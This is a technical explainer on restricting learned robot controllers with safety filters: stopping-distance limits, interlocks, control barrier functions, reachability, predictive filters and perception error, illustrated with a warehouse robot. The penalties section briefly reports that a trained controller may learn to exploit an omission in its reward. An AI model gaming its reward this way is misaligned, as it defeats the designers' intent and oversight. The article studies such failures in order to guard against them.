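# Restricting the actions of learned controllers: limits derived from physics and limits set by discrete state

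## What it means to restrict a controller's actions

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained to choose actions for a robot, a vehicle or another machine. Restricting its actions means limiting which of its choices can take effect at each moment. Engineers do this because training doesn't guarantee that any single choice will be good. A network may drive a vehicle well ten thousand times and badly the next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) observes that such networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees about their behavior. Engineers can instead check the network's output with a *safety filter*, a separate component between the controller and the motors and brakes that passes, changes or replaces each proposed action. The filter calculates some limits from speed and braking and takes others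 from a list of rules.

### A robot in a warehouse aisle

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review by the head of a company in the field, describes a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The robot has been told to move to a target pallet, and its controller issues a series of short velocity commands. Suppose a dropped crate lies in the aisle ahead.

The *state*, written s, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on the next decision. Here it consists of the robot's position and speed, the free distance to the crate, and the map of zones that the robot may and may not enter. The robot can only estimate the state from its sensors and map, and the estimate can be wrong. An *action*, a, is a command that the controller can issue, here a speed and a direction. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and a learned controller is a policy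 produced by training. In reinforcement learning, a widely used method, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards actions that received higher rewards.

The *permissible action set*, A(s), contains the actions that may take effect when the robot is in state s. For example, it includes full speed when the robot is in an empty aisle, but not when the robot is half a metre from the crate. *Guardian* (2025) presents the idea in its simplest form, as a function g outside the network that returns 1 for a permissible state-action pair and 0 for any other. A(s) is the set of all actions a for which g(s, a) = 1.

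Call a state safe if the robot violates no safety requirement in it, and call the set of all such states the *safe set*. An action that leads to a safe state can still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. The designer therefore needs a *control-invariant set*, a collection of safe states from each of which some available action keeps the robot inside the collection. (Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term "safe set" for an invariant collection and call the larger set the constraint set.) If A(s) contains only actions that keep the robot inside such a collection, the robot never runs out of permissible actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) prove this by induction in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that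 starts in the collection has a permissible action, which leads to another state in the collection, and so on until the task ends.

Krasowski and colleagues also distinguish the safe actions from the subset that a computer can verify as safe. A sound check never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject safe ones. This *conservatism* is a real drawback, because a robot that never moves would satisfy most safety requirements without doing its task.

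### Penalties and restrictions

There is a simpler way to make a learned controller careful, which is to subtract points during training whenever it does something dangerous. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, write the modified reward as

r(s, a) − β · max(h(s), 0),

where r is the reward for the task, h(s) is positive when the state violates the safety requirement and grows with the severity of the violation, and β is the weight that the designer gives to safety.

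The robot's behaviour then depends on the weight. A shortcut past the crate might earn the robot one extra point and end in a collision once in a hundred runs. If the penalty for a collision is 50 points, the shortcut loses the robot half a point on average in penalties and is still worth taking. If the penalty is 200 points, the average loss is two points and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. If it is 20,000 points, a collision risk of one in 20,000 is enough to cancel the extra point, and the robot may avoid aisles that a warehouse manager would want it to use. More generally, Zhang and colleagues write that a small weight can permit violations and a large one can make the policy over-cautious. *CSPO* (2026) also describes a mathematical difficulty with smooth penalties, such as one that grows with the square of the violation. The penalised problem typically matches the constrained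 one exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and large weights can make the learning signal noisier.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for any tolerance above zero, any sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance. But training at best approximates the optimal policy. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways the trained controller can fall short. The designer may leave a detail out of the reward, and the controller then learns to exploit the omission. The controller may also meet states in operation unlike any in its training, or learn to act safely but ignore the task.

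A more elaborate method trains the controller to maximise reward while keeping the expected total safety cost per run within a cap, instead of penalising unsafe behaviour. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that meeting such a cap guarantees nothing about an individual run. A robot that collides once in every hundred runs meets a cap of 0.01 collisions per run, even though that one collision could injure someone.

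A restriction acts on the controller's commands, not its reward. It stops a bad action from taking effect however strongly the network favours it, whereas a penalty only makes the action less likely. A restriction that is in place during training gives this protection throughout, even at the start, when the network chooses almost at random.

Penalties are still useful. Krasowski and colleagues note that a program can learn from penalties without an explicit model of the machine, whereas a restriction needs a model or rules in advance. Zhang and colleagues add that a filter that changes each command as little as possible ignores the longer-run task, so a controller trained without the filter may perform poorly once the filter starts to intervene. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends restrictions where a single violation would be catastrophic,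 and penalties for exploration in simulation, for preferences and for recoverable lapses such as slight speeding. It also recommends combining them, with penalties in training and a filter in operation. That seems right, since the filter can correct the commands the network has learned to propose before they reach the wheels.

### Limits from physics and limits from a list

A *physics-based limit* follows from a model of motion, of what the brakes and motors can do, and of sensor error. The simplest case is a speed limit that ensures the robot can stop within the free distance ahead. The robot in Or's example travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes a quarter of a second to perceive and react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and must keep 0.2 metres in reserve. It covers 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 0.45 metres while braking, so it needs 0.95 metres including the reserve.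 If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, its maximum speed falls to about 1.04 metres per second. The limit changes smoothly with the clearance, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each distance.

A *discrete limit* comes from a table that lists the allowed actions for each of a finite number of conditions of the machine and its surroundings. A typical entry is "No motion while the guard is open." The guard might be a gate in the fence around a work area, with a switch that signals whether the gate is open. While it is open, A(s) contains only one action, standing still, regardless of the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a machine's control system, such a rule is called an *interlock*. The restricted zones on the warehouse map work the same way.

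Even a rule as short as "no motion" needs some interpretation, because it could mean any of the three ways of stopping a machine in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Gao and colleagues describe these as cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to rest and then cutting the power, and bringing it to rest and leaving the power on.

Both kinds of limit apply in the warehouse. A command takes effect only if it passes the speed calculation and is on the list of commands allowed in the current condition.

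### When the controller proposes a forbidden action

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a safety filter as a combination of a monitor that scores the risk of the current state and proposed action, a fallback policy, and a means of intervening. Interventions take a few standard forms. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, which may be unrelated to the one the controller proposed. *Projection* changes the proposed action to the nearest permissible one, for example by reducing a requested speed of 1.2 metres per second to 1.04 if that is the limit. *Masking* removes impermissible actions before the controller chooses. A *fallback* is an action or backup controller that takes over when the filter rejects the proposal, such as a controlled stop. Or's scheme also allows the filter to pass the decision to a person.

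Projection fails when no action is permissible. A(s) may be empty, for example, if a crate falls directly in front of the moving robot. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to filters that rely on projection alone, and their own design chooses the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. Other designers use a fixed emergency response, which has to suit the particular machine. Gao and colleagues note that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting the power may release a load.

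### Why the network can remain a black box

None of this requires looking inside the network. The filter takes in the estimated state and the proposed action, and the distance the robot needs to stop is the same whether a neural network, a hand-written program or a person picked the speed. Hobbs and colleagues call the mechanism "entirely agnostic" to the structure of the controller, which in their account can even be a human pilot. So verifying the filter gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain the network. Masking is a partial exception because engineers need access to the step at which the network selects an action, though they still don't need to understand its weights.

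The assurance depends instead on the model, the sensors and the list of rules, and it fails if any of them is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees from a model become invalid when the real machine deviates from it significantly. If oil on the warehouse floor halves the robot's braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, a check that still assumes 1.6 will allow a speed of 1.2 metres per second at a clearance of 0.95 metres, and the robot will hit the crate at about 0.6 metres per second. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues require a *conformant* model, one conservative enough to cover disturbances to the real machine and what is not known about it.

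A filter with a perfect model can still fail if its sensor data is bad. In Or's example, the map is out of date or a pallet is hidden from view, and the controller proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter that screens instructions for harmful content passes "move to the target pallet", and so does the stopping-distance check if it takes its clearance from the faulty map. The result is what Or calls a silent failure, because the software keeps running and the controller's confidence stays high while the robot drives into something.

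A list of rules covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The guard rule does not protect a person who climbs over the fence. It also fails if the switch on the gate has jammed in the closed position. As Gao and colleagues point out more generally, verifying the logic of a rule does not establish that its terms correctly describe the scene. They also warn that if the filter and the controller depend on the same processor, power supply or position estimate, one fault can disable both.

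### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. For example, a proof about braking distance holds for infinitely many combinations of speed and clearance that nobody will ever test. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it cannot show that its assumptions fit a particular robot on a particular floor.

A machine-checked proof guards against slips in reasoning because a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, checks the whole argument. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that such a proof can establish that the model contains no errors of the kind in question, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) note in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot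 Teams* that people also make mistakes when they write the model and the requirements. The prover will then correctly verify the wrong model or check it against the wrong requirements.

Simulation can run the robot's real software in an artificial warehouse many times at little cost, and it includes physical detail that a formal model usually leaves out. However, it only samples the possible situations, and Mitsch and colleagues repeat the old rule that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. A simulator also relies on assumptions about friction, contact and sensing.

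A controlled test has real brakes, delays and sensor noise. But only a small number of trials can be run, because they take time and equipment, and some would be too dangerous with people nearby. Gao and colleagues show that if n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact bound is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50, so a robot that stopped in front of the crate in all 50 trials could still hit it about once in every 17 approaches. Webster and colleagues conclude that no single technique is adequate. They propose checking the same requirement by formal verification, simulation and experiment, then tracing the cause wherever the results disagree.

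The operating record is the only evidence that includes what nobody thought to model or test. A single well-investigated accident can show that an assumption was false. A record without accidents is harder to interpret, because its value depends on the hours of operation, the conditions, and how often people stepped in to help. Showing that a failure is very rare takes an impractically long record. Hobbs and colleagues report that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, which they relate to flight hours. By the 3/n formula, an operator would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate from the record alone.

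## Theory: action limits derived from motion and braking

A proof about a robot's motion starts from the room that the robot needs to stop. The 0.95 metres that the warehouse robot needs at 1.2 metres per second come from Or's formula

d_stop = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration they provide (a stood for an action in the previous section), and m a reserve. Each term makes its own assumption.

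The term vτ is the distance the robot covers before braking begins. The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed during this delay, which is 0.25 seconds in the example. If the robot is accelerating at 0.8 metres per second squared when the crate comes into view, it reaches 1.4 metres per second before the brakes act, and the stopping distance is 1.14 metres rather than 0.95.

The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance. A robot that slows from speed v at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the warehouse robot's speed would raise its braking distance from 0.45 to 1.8 metres at a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared.

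The designer chooses the reserve m rather than deriving it from mechanics. The reserve is 0.2 metres here and covers what the other terms leave out, such as an error in the measured distance.

Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop within a clearance d:

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2a(d − m)) − aτ.

The speed limit is 1.2 metres per second at a clearance of 0.95 metres, 0.66 metres per second at 0.5 metres, and zero when only the reserve is left.

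### From a distance to a set of velocities

A robot that can steer has a different clearance on every path, so the *dynamic window approach* applies the braking limit to each path separately. In *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) derived the method from the robot's motion dynamics. They tested it on the mobile robot RHINO, which drove safely at up to 95 centimetres per second around moving people.

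*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes a method that chooses among pairs (v, ω) of forward speed and turning rate, each of which sends the robot along a particular arc. The program first keeps only the pairs that the robot can reach within a short interval. These pairs form the "dynamic window". It then discards every pair whose path would not allow the robot to stop safely. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one with the highest score for progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle.

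*Dynamic Window Approach*, a page of software documentation, gives the test for a safe stop as

v ≤ √(2 · dist(v, ω) · a),

where dist(v, ω) is the free distance along the arc. This is the braking term of the stopping distance, solved for v, with no allowance for delay. Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and can change its speed by 0.4 in the next quarter of a second, so that its window runs from 0.8 to 1.6. If it has half a metre of free floor straight ahead after the reserve, it may drive straight at up to 1.26 metres per second. On an arc that passes beside the crate and has two metres free, every speed in the window is admissible. Including the quarter-second delay lowers the limit straight ahead to 0.93.

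The admissible pairs form a permissible action set A(s). A learned controller can replace the scoring rule and choose among them, which is a form of masking.

### Why checking only the next step fails

A simpler filter might recalculate every tenth of a second and reject a command only if it would cause a collision before the next calculation. This example ignores the delay and the reserve. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot moves 12 centimetres per step. When it is 13 centimetres from the crate, the filter still accepts full speed because the robot will end the step one centimetre short. Even with full braking after that, the robot will hit the crate at almost 1.2 metres per second. To avoid the collision, it had to start braking at least 45 centimetres from the crate. Checking two or three steps ahead would also fail unless those steps covered the robot's full stopping time.

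A control-invariant set makes the long look ahead unnecessary. Let C be the collection of all states in which

d − m ≥ v²/(2a),

so that the robot could stop before it used up the reserve. The filter now accepts a command only if the robot will still be in C at the end of the step. Some command always passes this test, namely full braking. In a step of length Δt, a robot under full braking travels vΔt − aΔt²/2. Its braking distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the difference between the two sides of the inequality stays the same.

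Full braking is therefore the permissible action that the induction in the previous section needs at every step. A robot that starts in C stays in C, with a clearance of at least m, for any number of steps, whatever the learned controller proposes.

For example, suppose the robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second and the crate is 0.75 metres away. That is 10 centimetres more than the robot needs for braking and the reserve. Holding its speed for another tenth of a second would leave it 2 centimetres short, so the filter rejects that command. Full braking would keep the 10-centimetre margin.

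The set is easy to write down here because full braking is obviously the safest action. For more complicated machines, a computer has to find the set. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues calculated such a set in advance, so during operation their program only had to check that every state the machine might reach next was inside it.

### Control barrier functions

The filter above accepts or rejects a command for a whole step. A *control barrier function* turns the same set into a continuous limit on the command. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Write u for the command and ḣ for the rate at which h changes. The command has to satisfy

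ḣ(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, which also goes by the name α. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. With a constant α, h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it can approach zero but never cross it.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) introduced this condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. It relaxes earlier conditions under which h could not decrease anywhere, so the warehouse robot could not approach the crate even from the far end of the aisle. They prove that any controller that meets the relaxed condition, and whose output doesn't change too abruptly with the state, keeps the machine inside the set. Conversely, they prove that if a system without a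 command input never leaves a closed and bounded set, the function that describes the set satisfies the condition for some α.

A filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second. Suppose that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u, as it does in many machines, and that the network proposes the command u_ref. The filter then finds the u that minimises

½‖u − u_ref‖²

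subject to ∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) ≥ −α(h(s)) and to the limits of the motors and brakes. This is projection, with the barrier condition as the definition of a permissible action. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that it can filter any reference command. Ames and colleagues report that related quadratic programs have run between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

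For the warehouse robot, let u be its acceleration along the aisle and leave out the delay for now. The barrier function is

h = d − m − v²/(2a).

The clearance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At a clearance of 1.5 metres and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, h is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.85 metres. If α is 1 per second, u can be at most −0.47, so the robot has to brake at 0.47 metres per second squared or harder. If α is 2, the robot may accelerate at up to 0.67. A network's command to accelerate at 0.5 would therefore be replaced by braking when α is 1 and passed unchanged when α is 2.

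Both settings are safe under the model's assumptions, but they differ in how early the robot slows down. To hold 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs αh ≥ v, so it has to start slowing at a clearance of 1.85 metres with α = 1 and 1.25 metres with α = 2. Full braking can start as late as 0.65 metres. On the edge of the set, where h = 0, the formula gives u ≤ −a, which is full braking for any α. The brakes can always deliver that in this model, so the filter always has a permissible command.

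If the robot continues at constant speed for a quarter of a second before the command takes effect, the clearance falls to 1.2 metres and h falls to 0.55. The robot then has to brake at 0.87 metres per second squared with α = 1, and even with α = 2 it has to brake at 0.13. A filter that ignored the delay would have allowed the robot to speed up.

### Reachability as a game against the disturbance

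The calculations so far assume that the brakes deliver exactly the modelled deceleration. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead calculates the worst case by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The controller chooses u to keep the robot away from the crate. The disturbance w, such as a slope or a slippery patch of floor, takes whatever value within a stated range brings the robot closest to the crate.

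The value of the game, V(s), is the smallest clearance beyond the reserve that will ever occur if both sides play as well as possible. If V(s) is zero or more, the controller can keep the robot safe against every disturbance in the range. The states with this property form the largest control-invariant set that exists for the problem. V satisfies the equation

min{ ℓ(s) − V(s), max_u min_w ∇V(s) · f(s, u, w) } = 0,

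where ℓ(s) = d − m is the present clearance beyond the reserve, and f(s, u, w) is the rate at which the state changes. The part ℓ(s) − V(s) ensures that the worst future clearance is never larger than the present one. If it is smaller, the other part has to be zero, which means that V stays constant while both sides play their best moves.

For the warehouse robot without disturbances, the solution is V = d − m − v²/(2a), the same function used as the barrier above. If a disturbance can reduce braking by up to 0.4 metres per second squared, a falls from 1.6 to 1.2 in the formula, and the distance at which full braking must begin rises from 0.65 to 0.80 metres. The method's advantage is that nobody has to guess the function. The designer supplies the equations of motion, the limits and the forbidden states, and the calculation returns the set.

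The equation is usually solved on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid for clearance and speed has 10,000 points. A grid for a robot with two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate has ten billion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, refers to work on splitting a system into smaller ones and on projecting it into fewer dimensions. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for a graphics processor that runs in real time on the robot itself. Faster hardware shortens the computation for a given grid, but at 100 values per variable, each extra variable still multiplies the work by 100.

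### A stored plan for stopping

A *predictive safety filter* searches for one safe plan from the robot's current state instead of calculating the set of all safe states. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place such a filter between a reinforcement-learning program and the machine. The filter checks whether each proposed command is safe to carry out or needs changing. To do so, it keeps updating a backup plan, which it calculates from a model learned from data, with an allowance for the model's uncertainty.

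In its basic form, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed one, violates no constraint and ends in a *safe terminal set*, states in which the machine can remain safely. Standing still in the aisle is one such state. If the filter finds a sequence, it lets the proposed action through and stores the rest as a backup. If it finds none at the next step, it can carry out the next action from the backup.

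Suppose the warehouse robot plans in steps of a quarter of a second. The network outputs a command to hold 1.2 metres per second while the crate is 1.1 metres away. The filter adds three steps of full braking, which reduce the speed to 0.8, 0.4 and zero. The robot would travel 0.30 metres in the first step and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 metres in the braking steps. It would stop after 0.75 metres, with 0.35 metres left. This is more than the reserve, so the filter passes the command and stores the three braking steps. One step later the crate is 0.8 metres away, and the network again outputs a command to hold the speed. The new plan would leave the robot only 0.05 metres from the crate, which is less than the reserve, so the filter rejects the command. It can start the stored braking or compute the mildest change that still allows a plan, which is braking at about 0.73 metres per second squared.

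The guarantee again comes from induction. A plan that is safe at one step remains safe after the robot carries out its first action, because the rest of the plan still leads to the terminal set. The filter therefore always has a fallback plan, provided the robot moves as the model predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. If the robot slides a little further than planned, there may be no plan that satisfies the constraints from its actual position. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the robot back towards states from which the original filter works. They demonstrate the method on numerical examples.

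### Limits that depend on other drivers

A crate doesn't move, but the car ahead on a road does, and a safe distance from it depends on what its driver might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. For two cars moving in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

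d_min = v_r ρ + ½cρ² + (v_r + cρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at c throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, it reduces to the warehouse formula without the reserve.

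Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, c = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres during its response time, reaches 21 metres per second, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

If the distance falls below this value, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than c during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it may not start until then. The proof, again by induction, divides the journey into intervals that each begin in a safe situation and shows that the proper response prevents a collision until the next safe situation. With several cars nearby, the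 program calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest. This works because no rule requires a car to accelerate away from a car behind it, which could conflict with having to brake for a car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof of the rule for motion along the lane.

The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse and never brakes harder than b_max. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and the rear car may hit it. The rear car can't measure how hard the car ahead can brake. A very high b_max would cover almost every car, but in the limit the rear car has to treat the front one as stationary. The safe distance in the example is then 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators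 to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. That seems reasonable, because the right balance between preventing collisions and keeping traffic moving can't be derived from mechanics.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they argue that there would be no accidents if every driver followed the rules. The rules don't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't prevent other cars from driving into it.

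The *Safety Force Field* has a similar aim. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (2019), Nistér, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA assign each vehicle a *safety procedure*, such as braking firmly to a stop. They then calculate its *claimed set*, the region of space and time it could occupy in any response between that procedure and its hardest braking. Each vehicle has to apply its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before its claimed set overlaps another's. The sets don't grow during the procedure, so they can't overlap if everyone complies. The calculation covers steering and braking together, which allows a car to edge diagonally into a crowded lane. The paper also states that nobody can guarantee safety against everything other drivers might do.

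### Brakes, disturbances and unnecessary stops

All of these proofs require an action that the machine can perform and that keeps it in the set. Ames and colleagues show how a plausible barrier function can violate this requirement. In their simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, so h = D − 1.8v, where v is the car's speed and D is its distance from the car ahead. The simulated car keeps its distance but exceeds the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because nothing in the calculation limits the force at the wheels. If it reaches the edge of the set at 22 metres per second while the car ahead is moving at 10, it has to brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 metres per second squared to keep h from falling. On a slippery road it may not be able to brake that hard, and the quadratic program then has no solution.

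They fix this by building the braking limit into h, as in the warehouse example. They derive two such functions for the car, a simple one that excludes some safe states and a more complicated one that excludes none if rolling resistance is ignored. For lane keeping, they apply the warehouse formula to sideways motion, so h is the distance to the edge of the permitted band minus the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways.

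Finding a suitable function is harder for other machines. The obvious candidate for the warehouse robot, h = d − m, fails because its rate of change is −v, which the commanded acceleration doesn't affect immediately. The command enters the condition only through the braking term. Ames and colleagues give a general construction for functions with this problem, but it may fail when the command has limits, a case they called an open question in 2016. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) still describe barrier functions that allow for disturbances as difficult to construct and often too conservative, especially for machines with many state variables and limited commands.

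A small disturbance may weaken the guarantee without removing it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the machine stays inside a slightly enlarged set. If a slope pushes the warehouse robot towards the crate at 0.2 metres per second squared, and α = 1, the barrier condition alone would allow h to fall to about −0.15 metres at a speed of 1.2 metres per second. That is within the 0.2 metre reserve, but to hold h there, the filter would have to command braking at 1.8 metres per second squared, and the brakes provide only 1.6. Full braking from the edge of the set still stops the robot after it has used about 6 centimetres of the reserve, but a steeper slope could use up all of it. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating h with a lower deceleration than the brakes can deliver, though the robot must then drive more slowly.

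Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, call the dynamic window approach safe by construction, but note that one can devise cases in which the robot never reaches its goal. Barrier functions can also leave a robot stuck. If the target pallet is directly behind the crate, the network keeps outputting forward commands, and the nearest permissible command is eventually to stand still. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) attributes such resting points to the filter itself. They are stable, so a small push doesn't free the robot, and a separate planner has to find a way around the crate.

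So and colleagues address a different source of conservatism. Reachability calculations commonly limit how large a disturbance can be at each moment, but not how long it can last. Suppose someone bumps into the warehouse robot, accelerating it forward at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The push adds only 0.3 metres per second to its speed. But if the filter has to allow for a push of that strength lasting indefinitely, brakes that provide 1.6 metres per second squared cannot stop the robot, and no state counts as safe.

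They therefore measure the total effort that a disturbance would need to cause a failure while the machine follows a fixed fallback policy. For the warehouse robot with full braking as the fallback, and with effort counted as the total speed that pushes add, this comes to

√(2a(d − m)) − v.

At a clearance of 1.5 metres and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, a disturbance would have to add 0.84 metres per second to push the robot into its reserve. If the designer allows for a disturbance of 0.3 metres per second, the filter has to switch to braking at a clearance of 0.90 metres instead of 0.65. So and colleagues prove that this kind of filter keeps the machine safe as long as the disturbance's total effort stays below the chosen budget. In their simulations, it was as safe as the safest of the filters with momentary limits and intervened less. They also tested it on a four-legged robot and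 on small drones. The budget suits brief shoves better than steady forces, because even a gentle slope that pulls on the robot constantly would eventually exceed any finite budget under the theorem's definition of total effort.

Because nobody can write a formula for the least effort for complicated machines, So and colleagues train neural networks to estimate it and to serve as the fallback policy. Their proofs apply to the exact value, and they state that they evaluate the learned estimate only by experiment. Such a filter is itself partly a learned controller, so engineers can no longer verify it while treating every network as a black box.

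## Theory: uncertain perception and degraded hardware

The proofs in the previous section assume that the filter has exact values for the distance to the crate and the robot's maximum deceleration. In practice, both values are estimates. A scanner may report 3 metres when the true distance is 2.7, and worn brakes or an oily floor may halve the deceleration.

### Safe in every possible state

Let y be a measurement and S(y) the set of all states that could have produced it. A robust filter permits a command u only if u would be permissible in every one of those states:

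A_robust(y) = { u : u ∈ A(s) for every s in S(y) }.

For the robot in the aisle, suppose the measured clearance d is never wrong by more than ε, the *perception error bound*. The crate may then be as close as d − ε. Any speed that is safe at this distance is also safe at a larger one, so the filter only needs to check the worst case:

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2a(d − ε − m)) − aτ.

At a measured clearance of 3 metres, the speed limit is 2.62 metres per second if the measurement is exact, 2.46 if the error bound is 0.3 metres, and 1.68 if the bound is 1.5 metres. These figures assume the usual delay of 0.25 seconds, deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and reserve of 0.2 metres.

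The same reasoning applies to the brakes. If the deceleration may have halved, the filter has to calculate with 0.8 instead of 1.6:

| Perception error bound | Speed limit, normal braking | Speed limit, half braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.62 m/s | 1.93 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 2.46 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.68 m/s | 1.26 m/s |

The robust rule can forbid every action even when each possible state has a safe one. Suppose the robot is too close to the crate to stop but could still steer around it, and its camera can't tell which side of the aisle the crate is on. Steering to either side is safe only if the crate is on the other, so the rule forbids both. Until the robot knows which side is clear, it therefore has to stay slow enough to stop before reaching the crate.

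If a new measurement in a straight aisle means the robot could already be too close to an obstacle to stop, no command passes the check. Full braking still prevents the collision if the robot's true state is inside the control-invariant set.

### A barrier condition with room for error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply the robust rule to control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin h may shrink. They have in mind machines that estimate their state from camera images with a learned program. The exact rule would require a single command that satisfies the barrier condition in every state in S(y), which is difficult to verify and to build into a fast optimisation. They instead evaluate the condition at the estimated state ŝ and subtract an allowance for the error:

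∇h(ŝ) · (f(ŝ) + g(ŝ)u) − ε(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(ŝ)).

The constants L_f, L_α and L_g bound how quickly ∇h · f, α(h) and ∇h · g can change with the state. If the estimate is off by at most ε, each of these quantities is off by at most ε times its constant. The filter subtracts the largest possible total error.

If only the clearance is uncertain, L_f and L_g are zero for the warehouse robot, and the condition reduces to

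u ≤ a(α(h − ε)/v − 1).

At a clearance of 1.5 metres and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, with α = 1 per second, the robot has to brake at 0.47 metres per second squared if the measurement is exact, and at 0.87 metres per second squared if the error bound is 0.3 metres.

The term with ‖u‖ matters when the speed is uncertain too. Braking raises h at a rate proportional to the speed, so an error in the speed makes the effect of the command uncertain, and a larger command increases this uncertainty. The term also turns the quadratic program into a *second-order cone program*. The filter still computes the command closest to the network's proposal, and the problem is still convex, with efficient solvers available.

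The program has no solution if the possible error outweighs anything the command can achieve. One unit of command raises the left side by at most ‖∇h · g‖ and adds εL_g to the allowance. If the allowance grows faster, a larger command only makes things worse, and the machine has to satisfy the condition without any command at all. Dean and colleagues conclude that a solution exists if

ε < max{ ‖∇h · g‖ / L_g , (∇h · f + α(h)) / (L_f + L_α) }

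at the estimated state. For an error in the warehouse robot's speed, the first ratio is simply the estimated speed. If the estimate is 0.05 metres per second and may be wrong by 0.1, the robot might be rolling backwards, and a command to brake its forward motion would speed it up.

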